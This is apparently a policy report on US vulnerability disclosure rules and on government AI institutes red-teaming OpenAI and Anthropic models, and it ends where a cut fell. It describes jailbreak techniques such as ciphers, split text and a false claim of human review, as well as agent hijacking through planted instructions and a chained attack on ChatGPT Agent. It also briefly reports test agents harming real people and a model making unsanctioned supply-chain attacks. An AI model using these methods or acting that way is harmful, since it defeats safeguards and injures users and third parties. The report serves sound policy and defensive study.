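# Will governments disclose the AI flaws they find? Software vulnerability policy and state testing of AI models

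## Software flaws, AI flaws and the governments that look for them

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a software maker about a weakness in its product so that the maker can fix it. Governments also find such weaknesses but do not always disclose them. An intelligence agency can use a weakness in a phone's software to read a foreign official's messages, and it loses that access once the maker fixes the weakness. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a weakness, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Since 2023, some governments have also looked for weaknesses in AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Government testers usually report what they find to the company that built the model, but no published rule requires them to.

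### From bug to patch

Suppose a program asks for a user name and reserves memory for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length of the input. If someone types 500 characters, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where the program may keep a record of which instruction to run next. Usually the program just crashes. But someone who chooses the excess characters carefully can overwrite that record and make the computer run their own commands.

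People find such mistakes by reading code or by feeding a program millions of malformed inputs and watching for crashes, and AI models now do both. A flaw is called a *zero-day* while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to write a patch. A crash alone is of little use to an attacker, who needs an *exploit*, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do something the system should prevent. Writing a reliable exploit can take longer than finding the flaw, because modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory to make such attacks harder.

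A finder who wants the flaw repaired normally follows *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the maker privately first and publishing once a fix is ready or a deadline, commonly ninety days, has passed. The private period keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before users have a defence, and the deadline pressures a maker who would rather do nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces these practices back about forty years in *Securing AI* and credits them with shortening the time between discovery and repair in many cases.

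The maker reproduces the fault, corrects the code (here, by adding one check on length), tests that the correction breaks nothing else and releases a patch. The patch protects only users who install it. For a while it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and build an exploit to use against people who haven't updated. Agencies therefore press users to update quickly. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language widely used on web servers.

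Administrators have reason to hesitate to install updates, because an update can break a working system. The NSA had a network outage that stemmed from patching PHP flaws, according to the director of national intelligence and other sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

Events often don't follow this order. In September 2026 attackers were exploiting zero-days in NetScaler, a Citrix product that manages traffic into company networks, before Citrix had released a patch. Customers had only unofficial warnings for a weekend, and Kapko (2026) reported in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* that the official warning came too late for some of them. Two weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, was urging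 the same customers to patch again. Jones (2026) noted in *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed* that a new critical flaw had emerged while they were still dealing with other recent ones.

### From jailbreak to retest

A developer produces an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until its output fits a vast body of examples, so the model has no faulty line of code that a programmer could correct. CSET argued that because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape the model, its flaws are often harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. An *AI flaw* is a weakness in a model or in its safeguards. A bug in the ordinary software around the model, such as one that lets an intruder into the computers running it, is a software flaw, and the maker can patch it like any other.

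Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. Many also add a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what these safeguards should block.

Most of the jailbreaks relevant here come from *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system with permission to find its flaws. A tester might first ask a forbidden question outright and get a refusal. The tester then puts the question in a story, translates it into a rare language, or spreads it over ten innocent-looking messages, and notes how far each version gets. One version might get past the classifier but still be refused by the model, while another might produce an answer too garbled to be useful. Eventually, perhaps after weeks, a version produces a full and accurate answer.

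If the same wrapping works for a wide range of other forbidden questions, it is a *universal jailbreak*, and an attacker who has it doesn't have to start over for each question. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A useful report to the developer contains the exact text of the attack, the model's replies and a count of how often the attack worked, since a model can answer the same input differently each time. The developer repeats the attack, then writes or generates many variations on it and adds them, labelled as attacks, to the examples from which the classifier learns. The developer also has to add harmless requests that look similar, or the retrained classifier will start blocking legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students. A company that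 runs the model on its own servers can then switch on the new classifier for every user at once, without anyone installing anything. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot do this for copies that others have downloaded.

The tester then retries the old attack, which should now fail, and tries reworded versions, some of which may succeed. A length check permanently blocks the overlong user name, but a retrained classifier only recognises more attacks than it did before, so the tester and the developer may repeat this process many times.

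In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, whereas in *agent hijacking* the user is the victim. An AI agent is a model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by reading their email, browsing the web or running programs. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as white text on a white web page telling it to send the user's files to an outside address, and the agent obeys as though the user had typed them. For a spy, this is much closer to a classic software exploit than a jailbreak is, because it gives access to someone else's files.

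### Why states look, and how one agency can hold both jobs

Governments look for flaws partly to protect their own systems, as any large organisation does. Tax offices, hospitals and armies run on commercial software, and governments want to find its flaws before foreign intelligence services do. They also use flaws to break into other people's systems. An intelligence agency with an exploit for a phone can read messages on the device itself, where encryption no longer hides them, and armed forces can use exploits to disable an opponent's equipment. Police also use exploits, often to open a suspect's locked phone.

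Governments use many of the same products as the people they spy on. A flaw in a popular phone exposes both the foreign minister whom an agency is watching and the minister for whom the agency works, and a patch would protect both. The agency therefore has to choose between disclosing the flaw and *retaining* it, which means keeping it secret from the maker, usually for later use. Officials call the competing government interests in a flaw *equities*. These include defence, intelligence, law enforcement, commerce and foreign relations. Commerce and foreign relations suffer when customers or allies discover that a government left them exposed.

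In the United States, much of this competition takes place within the NSA, which collects signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and also works to protect American systems. Britain has a similar arrangement. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is the parent of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on how to defend themselves.

Combining attack and defence in one agency has practical advantages. Breaking into a foreign network takes much the same skill as finding ways into one's own, and few people have it. An agency that attacks also knows what attackers do. But the arrangement creates a standing conflict of interest. When an analyst finds a flaw in a common router, some colleagues will want to use it against a foreign ministry, while others will want to tell the manufacturer promptly. The VEP brings other departments into that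 choice.

### The AI institutes

States set up new bodies to test AI models. Britain's opened on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, when the government turned its temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Part of the case for a state tester was that judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require secret government knowledge. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could run evaluations touching national security. The same paper planned attacks on safeguards, both on whole AI systems and on single components. It gave the institute no regulatory powers and no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

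On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation UK AISI. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's concerns and promised closer work with the national security community, including the NCSC. UK AISI therefore has a branch of Britain's signals intelligence agency as a partner, but is not part of that agency.

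Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The Department of Commerce (2023) placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticized "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but said the center would still test systems to "identify vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad".

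Reports from October 2026 onwards refer to CAISI as CAISSI, short for its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it on 28 October as "recently renamed". The new name matches the wording of an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the language of the executive branch. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition of the new term from the statutory definition of the old one. The new term is therefore not limited to machines cleverer than people.

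The centre's work did not change with its name either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the same page still carries an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

Those tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and joint work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. They do not include telling developers about flaws, although the centre has an obvious opportunity to do so when it tests a company's model by agreement. The British institute promised in 2023 to "appropriately share its findings" with private companies, policymakers, regulators, foreign partners and the public, which still requires someone to judge what is appropriate.

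The institutes are also no longer the only state bodies that examine new models. The NSA is to evaluate them against a secret benchmark under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. An agency whose other work depends on getting into foreign systems will therefore also test AI models. When a state finds an AI flaw, does it tell the developer, and who decides?

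## How the United States decides whether to disclose a software flaw

A board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose a software flaw, under rules that have been public since November 2017. These rules are the closest thing the United States has to a published rule on AI flaws, and their wording may already cover some of those flaws.

### From a classified policy to a public charter

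The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) grew out of planning for cyber operations. Polley (2022), in *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, traces it to January 2008, when President George W. Bush signed a classified directive that called for a plan to use offensive methods to defend American networks. A working group under the director of national intelligence then wrote the first version of the process, a classified policy dated 16 February 2010.

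The redacted copy of that policy, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), already contains much of today's procedure. Agencies had to submit any flaw that was newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA kept the records. A board of senior officials took a majority vote if it could not agree, and the losing side could appeal. Agencies could not tell anyone outside the government about the flaw until the process ended. The stated aim was to serve the government's own missions, including intelligence and military operations as well as cybersecurity.

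For several years most agencies ignored the review process. Michael Daniel, President Barack Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalled that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that it did so internally, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

That changed in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a free software library called OpenSSL that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to eavesdrop on connections and steal data. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had kept it for spying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this in the first public mention of the VEP. The National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, added that officials should disclose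 flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need, according to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014).

Later that month, Daniel (2014) listed in *Heartbleed* nine things he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed withholding a flaw. Four concern the danger of leaving it open: how heavily the internet's core, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems rely on the product; whether the unpatched flaw poses a significant risk; how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it; and whether the government would notice someone else using it. Three concern intelligence: how badly the government needs the information it could get by using the flaw, whether it could get that information another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. The other two are how likely someone else is to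 discover the flaw and whether anyone can fix it.

Officials were somewhat inconsistent about whether they would have disclosed Heartbleed. ODNI insisted that the government would have disclosed such a severe flaw. Route Fifty's *Would the government have told us about Heartbleed?* (2014) took Daniel's post to mean that it might not have, since Daniel wrote that disclosure was right "in the majority of cases" but could deprive the government of crucial intelligence.

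The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued to see the policy. The EFF's redacted copy dates from September 2015, and Polley dates a release to January 2016, with about half of the text still blacked out. The White House published a rewritten charter on 15 November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack, which relied on EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, promised annual reports with figures and predicted that they would refute claims of "massive stockpiles".

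The new charter opens by giving priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity. It favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. But the board judges each flaw by the overall best interest of the government's missions, a test much like that of 2010. The charter does not define an overriding interest, so the board has wide discretion.

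### From discovery to decision

Suppose an engineer at an agency finds a flaw in a common router. The agency first checks it against the same threshold as in 2010, which requires a flaw to be "newly discovered" and "not publicly known". The first term means that the government did not already know about the flaw. The second means that the maker is unaware of it, that nothing about it is in the public domain, or both. If the flaw meets the threshold, the agency sends the secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose it or to "restrict" it, the charter's word for retaining it.

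The NSA still serves as the secretariat, although the White House coordinator can give the job to another agency if its head agrees. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other members. They then have five working days to claim an interest, or "equity", in the flaw, and those that do must say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If an agency disagrees, its experts have seven working days to settle the matter with the secretariat and the submitting agency's experts. If they cannot, each side puts its options to the Equities Review Board.

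The board meets monthly. Its permanent members are the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, together with the CIA, ODNI and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. The Defense seat covers the NSA and Cyber Command, and the Justice seat covers the FBI. Other agencies can take part if they show that a flaw affects them, but Polley notes that the charter does not specify how they would learn of the flaw.

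The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot, though one former member told Polley that the board never voted during their time on it. An agency with a stake in the flaw then has five working days to contest the result and give its reasons. Disputes go up through the National Security Council's system and can reach a committee of deputies, a committee of cabinet members or the council itself.

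After a decision to disclose a flaw, the submitting agency informs the software's maker, within seven working days where possible. If nobody wants to keep the flaw secret, the deadlines for notice, replies and disclosure add up to thirteen working days, not counting any wait for the board's monthly meeting. In a disputed case, the experts' talks and any appeal add more time. The agency must also follow up so that the board can judge whether the maker has dealt with the flaw properly. If the maker hasn't, the government can take "other mitigation steps", which the charter does not specify.

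If the board restricts the flaw, it must review it every year until it releases the flaw, the flaw becomes public or someone mitigates it. An agency that sees attackers using a restricted flaw must tell the secretariat immediately, and the board must then meet within one working day. According to Zero Day, the board also has intermediate options: it can inform only selected organisations, limit how the government uses the flaw, or let the maker know by unspecified "indirect means".

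### What the board weighs

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups, and an annex lists questions under each. In substance they are as follows.

| Equities | What the board considers |
|---|---|
| Defensive: threat | How widely people use the product, which systems and industries depend on it, and how likely an attacker who knew of the flaw would be to exploit it |
| Defensive: vulnerability | What access, knowledge or further flaws an attacker would need, and how likely an attacker is to obtain them |
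| Defensive: impact | How much users rely on the product, how much damage an attack could do, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the risk of attackers learning from it |
| Defensive: mitigation | What else would reduce the risk, how likely the maker is to produce an effective patch and how soon, what share of systems would have it within a year, and whether the government could detect an attack |
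| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational: value | What the flaw could contribute to intelligence, cyber operations or criminal evidence, now and later, and how effective it would be |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational: impact | Whether it would help against hostile hackers or priority targets or protect soldiers and civilians, whether other means would do as well, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods |
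| Commercial | What it would do to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out |
| International partnership | What it would do to the government's foreign relations if its knowledge of the flaw came out |

The commercial and international groups each have one question, and both are about embarrassment to the government. Neither covers the harm an attack would do to a company or a foreign hospital. Polley found almost nothing on ordinary citizens beyond whether enough of them would install a patch.

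Many of the defensive questions require forecasts, and the charter gives no formula for making or combining them. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to gauge such risks. The company may know how many direct customers use a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or banking machines.

Former participants told Polley that the board also considers how quickly a company tends to produce patches and whether it will produce one at all. A company that has discontinued a product may not want to pay for repairs, and the government generally cannot force it to make them. In such a case, disclosure ends the agencies' access and may protect nobody. About one interviewee in ten thought the board should ignore the company's likely reaction, because its duty is to the public and not to vendors.

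### Flaws that never reach the board

Some flaws that meet the threshold still skip the review. The largest category covers flaws subject to agreements with partners or connected to sensitive operations, and the details are in a classified annex. If an ally shares a flaw on condition that the United States keeps it secret, American officials may have to do so even if the board would have preferred to disclose it.

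The same can happen with a flaw that an agency buys. A seller who wants to offer the flaw to other customers will insist on a non-disclosure agreement, because a patch would make the flaw worthless. For example, the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. When a reporter asked why the bureau had not submitted the flaw for review, its director, James Comey, described the VEP as an informal process that did not cover flaws under such agreements, according to Polley.

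Critics worried that agencies could label almost any law enforcement or defence work a "sensitive operation". As a safeguard, the board receives a count of the exempted flaws at each meeting under the charter. The count shows members whether exceptions are increasing, but not whether an agency used them properly.

Other flaws are exempt because their disclosure should not be delayed. If the government learns of a flaw through security research or while helping a private company respond to an attack, the preference under the charter is to disclose it as soon as possible.

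The charter also lists things that do not count as vulnerabilities under the review. One is misconfiguration, such as when an administrator switches off a security feature to make a system easier to use. Another is the use of tools, techniques or scripts to make a device do more or less than its designers intended. A third is the discovery that a device has no security features. These exclusions keep the board from spending time on users' mistakes and on products that were never secure, but the drafters had conventional devices in mind.

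### What the published figures show

Officials have said they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through the process. Without a total, the public cannot tell whether the government withholds three flaws or three hundred. The percentage also excludes exempted flaws, and it counts a serious flaw in a popular phone the same as a minor one in an obscure program. An agency could disclose nine flaws it had no use for, keep the one it valued most, and report a 90 percent disclosure rate.

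Congress tried to get better figures by passing a law in December 2019 that requires ODNI to give the intelligence committees a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and exempted. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and, according to Zero Day, how many of those the makers then patched. ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018, but Zero Day found that it had released only the one for the 2023 fiscal year. No later one appears to be public.

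That appendix, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is one page long. It reports that 39 flaws were disclosed to makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. ODNI did not say how many makers had issued patches, because it said the intelligence community does not collect that information. This seems inconsistent with the charter, which requires the disclosing agency to follow up on the maker's response. The 2010 policy had already required agencies to report on mitigations.

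The ten older flaws show that the yearly review sometimes leads to disclosure. If the board disclosed 90 percent of new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures imply that it retained about three new flaws. At that rate, it would take more than three years to accumulate ten. So the board may have reviewed many more flaws in earlier years, disclosed a smaller share of them on first review, or counted late disclosures towards the 90 percent. The appendix doesn't give enough information to tell which of these happened, how long the agencies had held the ten flaws, or why the board changed its mind. The reason would matter to anyone studying how often a second party finds a flaw that the government already has.

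Senator Ron Wyden published the document, and one of his aides told Zero Day that the public still doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many cases are appealed.

The reporting duty is the only part of the VEP that Congress has put into law. A president can change the rest, as long as the intelligence committees are told of significant changes. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who used to work at CISA, told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) calls for changes to the process because AI is finding a growing number of flaws.

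### What insiders told Polley

Official figures are scarce, so Polley's dissertation at the RAND Corporation's graduate school is the most systematic public evidence on how the process works in practice. Polley identified 43 experts on it, contacted 32 and interviewed 19 by telephone. Many had dealt with the VEP in government, and others had studied it for years. Polley took detailed notes, sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each theme. No new themes appeared after the thirteenth interview.

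About 90 percent believed that an agency's mission influences how its representative votes. Most did not object, since a representative is there to argue the agency's case. They were more troubled by the balance of the board. About 82 percent thought the majority held by intelligence and law enforcement agencies was, or might be, a problem for the board's decisions, and about 73 percent wanted better representation for consumers and industry. They could not agree on how to provide it. A company on the board might learn of a flaw in its own product and patch it before the board decided, and even carefully worded questions to an outside panel could reveal the flaw.

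About 80 percent nevertheless thought the NSA should remain the secretariat. They valued its technical skill and considered the job administrative. One dissenter pointed out that the secretariat keeps the list of flaws and could leave one off.

Around 85 percent wanted some way to enforce the charter, but only a quarter wanted a statute. The others preferred an executive order or a presidential memorandum, which a president can revise more easily as technology changes. Polley made that preference the first of eleven recommendations. The other ten include publishing the annual reports, defining an overriding interest and adding questions about citizens, companies and people abroad.

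The percentages are imprecise because each of the 19 interviewees accounts for about five points. Only three interviewees came from the intelligence community, and most of those who declined were working in government or intelligence at the time, so the sample leans towards former officials and outside researchers. The interviews are better evidence of how the process works and what worries people who know it than of how often the board makes the wrong decision.

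Polley's interviewees all agreed that the VEP should stick to software flaws. Polley had asked about widening it to other matters, such as the techniques that attackers combine with zero-days, but they feared that a broader remit would make a very technical discussion more general. One thought the country had no adequate framework for police use of emerging technology, but that the VEP was the wrong place to build it. Polley's dissertation appeared in February 2022, before governments had begun testing chatbots for jailbreaks, so this agreement reflects a general wish to keep the process narrow rather than a considered judgement about AI.

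### Would an AI flaw enter the process?

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that "could be exploited or impact confidentiality, integrity, or availability of information". The charter's examples include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. The definition does not require a faulty line of code, so an AI flaw could qualify in principle.

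The easiest case is a bug in model-serving software, the program that receives users' requests and passes them to the model. Suppose a missing length check lets an intruder run commands on the server and read other people's conversations. This is an ordinary software flaw, so if it is new and the maker doesn't know about it, the agency that finds it has to submit it unless an exception for partners or operations applies.

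A hijack that gives an attacker remote control of an AI agent is harder to classify, though some hijacks depend on a conventional defect. GCVE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor*, a page in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes one such defect in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Because of a default setting in versions before 0.51.0, an attacker able to get a certain type of file written could make the program send a web request that might leak information. GCVE catalogues this like any other software flaw, and officials would presumably treat it the same way under the VEP.

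Other hijacks require only planted instructions, without any such defect. They still fit the definition, since the attacker can read or alter the victim's files. But an agency that didn't want to submit the hijack could cite the exclusions. It could call the problem a misconfiguration if the user had allowed the agent to act without asking permission. It could also argue that the attacker had only used the agent's normal ability to read and follow text in an unintended way.

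The threshold for entering the process is uncertain too. Security researchers have known for years that planted instructions can hijack agents, so an official might call the weakness publicly known. Another could reply that nobody outside the agency knows the particular text that works on this agent. That reply would be right for ordinary software, where each missing length check is a separate flaw in a separate piece of code, even though programmers have long known about such mistakes in general. But many different hijacks may exploit one underlying weakness in the same model. The sensible reading is that a new and reliable method of taking over an agent should enter the process, because it has the same effect as a classic exploit, but the policy's wording does not settle the matter.

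A jailbreak of a hosted model, meaning one that the developer runs on its own servers, has the weakest claim to enter the process, and most such jailbreaks would probably stay outside it. Because the definition uses the word "or", a literal reading would cover any weakness that "could be exploited", including a safety classifier's failure to block a request for nerve agent instructions. But the rest of the phrase comes from information security, where the concern is that someone might steal, alter or block access to information. A user who extracts dangerous advice from a chatbot does none of these. The exclusion for unintended use also fits, because the user types into the same box as everyone else and gets the model to do more than its developer wanted. A jailbreak that made the model reveal another customer's conversation would have a much stronger case for entry.

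When a jailbreak falls outside the VEP, the agency can report it to the developer the same day, or keep it secret without a vote, an appeal or a yearly review. Putting jailbreaks through the VEP could slow down an agency that wants to disclose them. Under the 2010 policy, officials had to run the process before telling anyone outside the government. A similar rule for jailbreaks would make a CAISI tester wait for the NSA to notify the other members and for those members to reply. The exemption for security research might spare the tester that delay, but it is unclear whether it would cover tests under a confidential agreement with a developer, or tests that CAISI runs jointly with an intelligence agency.

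## How government AI institutes test models and report to developers

OpenAI and Anthropic let government institutes test their models under voluntary agreements. In the cases that have become public, the institute told the company about the flaws it found. Almost all of the evidence comes from the companies and institutes themselves, who have described the work in some detail. Their accounts can't show how often an institute keeps a flaw secret, because nobody would publish an account of that.

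### The agreement

The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. It was to receive their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to UK AISI.

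On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. It had signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

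Companies can decline to let government institutes test their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports on 25 September that neither company would give UK AISI its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. UK AISI still had some access, however. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published three days later, describes tests that the institute ran on an OpenAI model before its release.

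Because developers share their models voluntarily, they have some leverage over what an institute does with the flaws it finds. A company that learned an institute had kept a flaw from it could refuse to share its next model with that institute.

### What the developer hands over

Government testers start with much more access to a model than an outside attacker has. An attacker can type requests into a chatbot and see whether it answers, but the company may close the account after too many suspicious attempts. The developers described the access they gave government testers in two posts dated 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

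| Kind of access | OpenAI to UK AISI | Anthropic to both institutes | Use to the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less protected models | Versions without certain guardrails | Versions ranging from no protection to full safeguards | Develop an attack on a weak version, then adapt it to stronger ones |
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Early versions of its classifiers | Find flaws before the safeguards go into use |
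| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, specific prohibited requests and scoring criteria | Concentrate on likely weak points |
| Live signals | The written reasoning of its safety monitor models | Classifier scores | Learn more from each attempt than whether it failed |
| Relaxed enforcement | Some protections and account bans switched off | None described | Test one component at a time and keep the account |

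Testers can also use an unprotected model for comparison. If a jailbreak gets past every safeguard but produces a much worse answer than the unprotected model gives, the jailbreak is less dangerous than it looks.

This access speeds up the search, but it makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI noted that UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to find for malicious users without its access and expertise. An institute may therefore report a flaw that no criminal is close to discovering. For the same reason, an intelligence agency that learned of the flaw might expect no one else to exploit it for a while.

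The documents are sensitive even before testing begins. Anthropic gave the institutes a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about, so a government can learn of a model's weaknesses without finding them itself.

Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that, during one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents it had given internet access had taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed their design, with support from the NCSC. It could then resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

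### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to it, which helped its team understand the system's design, and the team attacked the product after its release in July 2025. The team found two new security flaws, both conventional software vulnerabilities. At first the testers thought an attacker could not exploit them because other protections in the product would block the attack.

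The testers then combined the two flaws with an agent hijack. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

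CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, by OpenAI's account. The fix may have been quick partly because the attack relied on conventional software flaws as well as planted instructions. Every step of such an attack has to work, so a developer can stop it by correcting one ordinary bug, even if other planted instructions could still hijack the agent.

An intelligence agency could have used this attack, because people were already using the product, OpenAI didn't know about the flaws, and the attack gave access to other people's accounts. Reporting it to OpenAI is the best public evidence that an American institute will disclose flaws that would be valuable to spies, although this is only one case and the account comes from OpenAI, which benefited.

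The two software flaws also seem to meet the VEP's threshold. The VEP's deadlines allow thirteen working days even when nobody objects to disclosure, but OpenAI's use of the word "immediately" suggests that CAISI did not wait for a review. Officials may have relied on the charter's exemption for flaws that the government learns of through security research, or they may not have considered the VEP. Neither OpenAI nor CAISI mentioned the process in its public statements.

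### Months of repairs and retests

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. A team with expertise in both biosecurity and attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks. The two sides met about once a week between rounds of attacks and fixes, and OpenAI used earlier results to build special configurations for the next tests.

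UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, for instance to fix configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. These faults are more like ordinary software bugs, such as a missing length check, than like a classifier misjudging a request. Other reports led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

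OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but the testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off its bans. This is OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's opinion, and OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the repairs. UK AISI's contribution is also hard to separate from that of OpenAI's other biological testing, which totaled more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

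Both institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's main safety classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They tested several versions before release and continued afterwards, in daily contact with the company during critical phases. In early versions, a false claim that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifier entirely, until Anthropic patched the flaw. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic used these attacks to improve its detection and filtering.

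One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that attack. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working from that result when it published its post. It did not say how many flaws were found in total, how long repairs took, or which institute found each flaw.

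Researchers outside government usually have a harder time. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how developers respond to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Developers listen to its findings, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Researchers must be accepted into these programmes, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get the company's consent before telling anyone else about their findings.

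The institutes have closer contact with developers, but they have no published guarantee that developers will fix reported flaws either. NIST describes the improvements that companies make under the 2026 agreements as voluntary.

### Who decides what to publish

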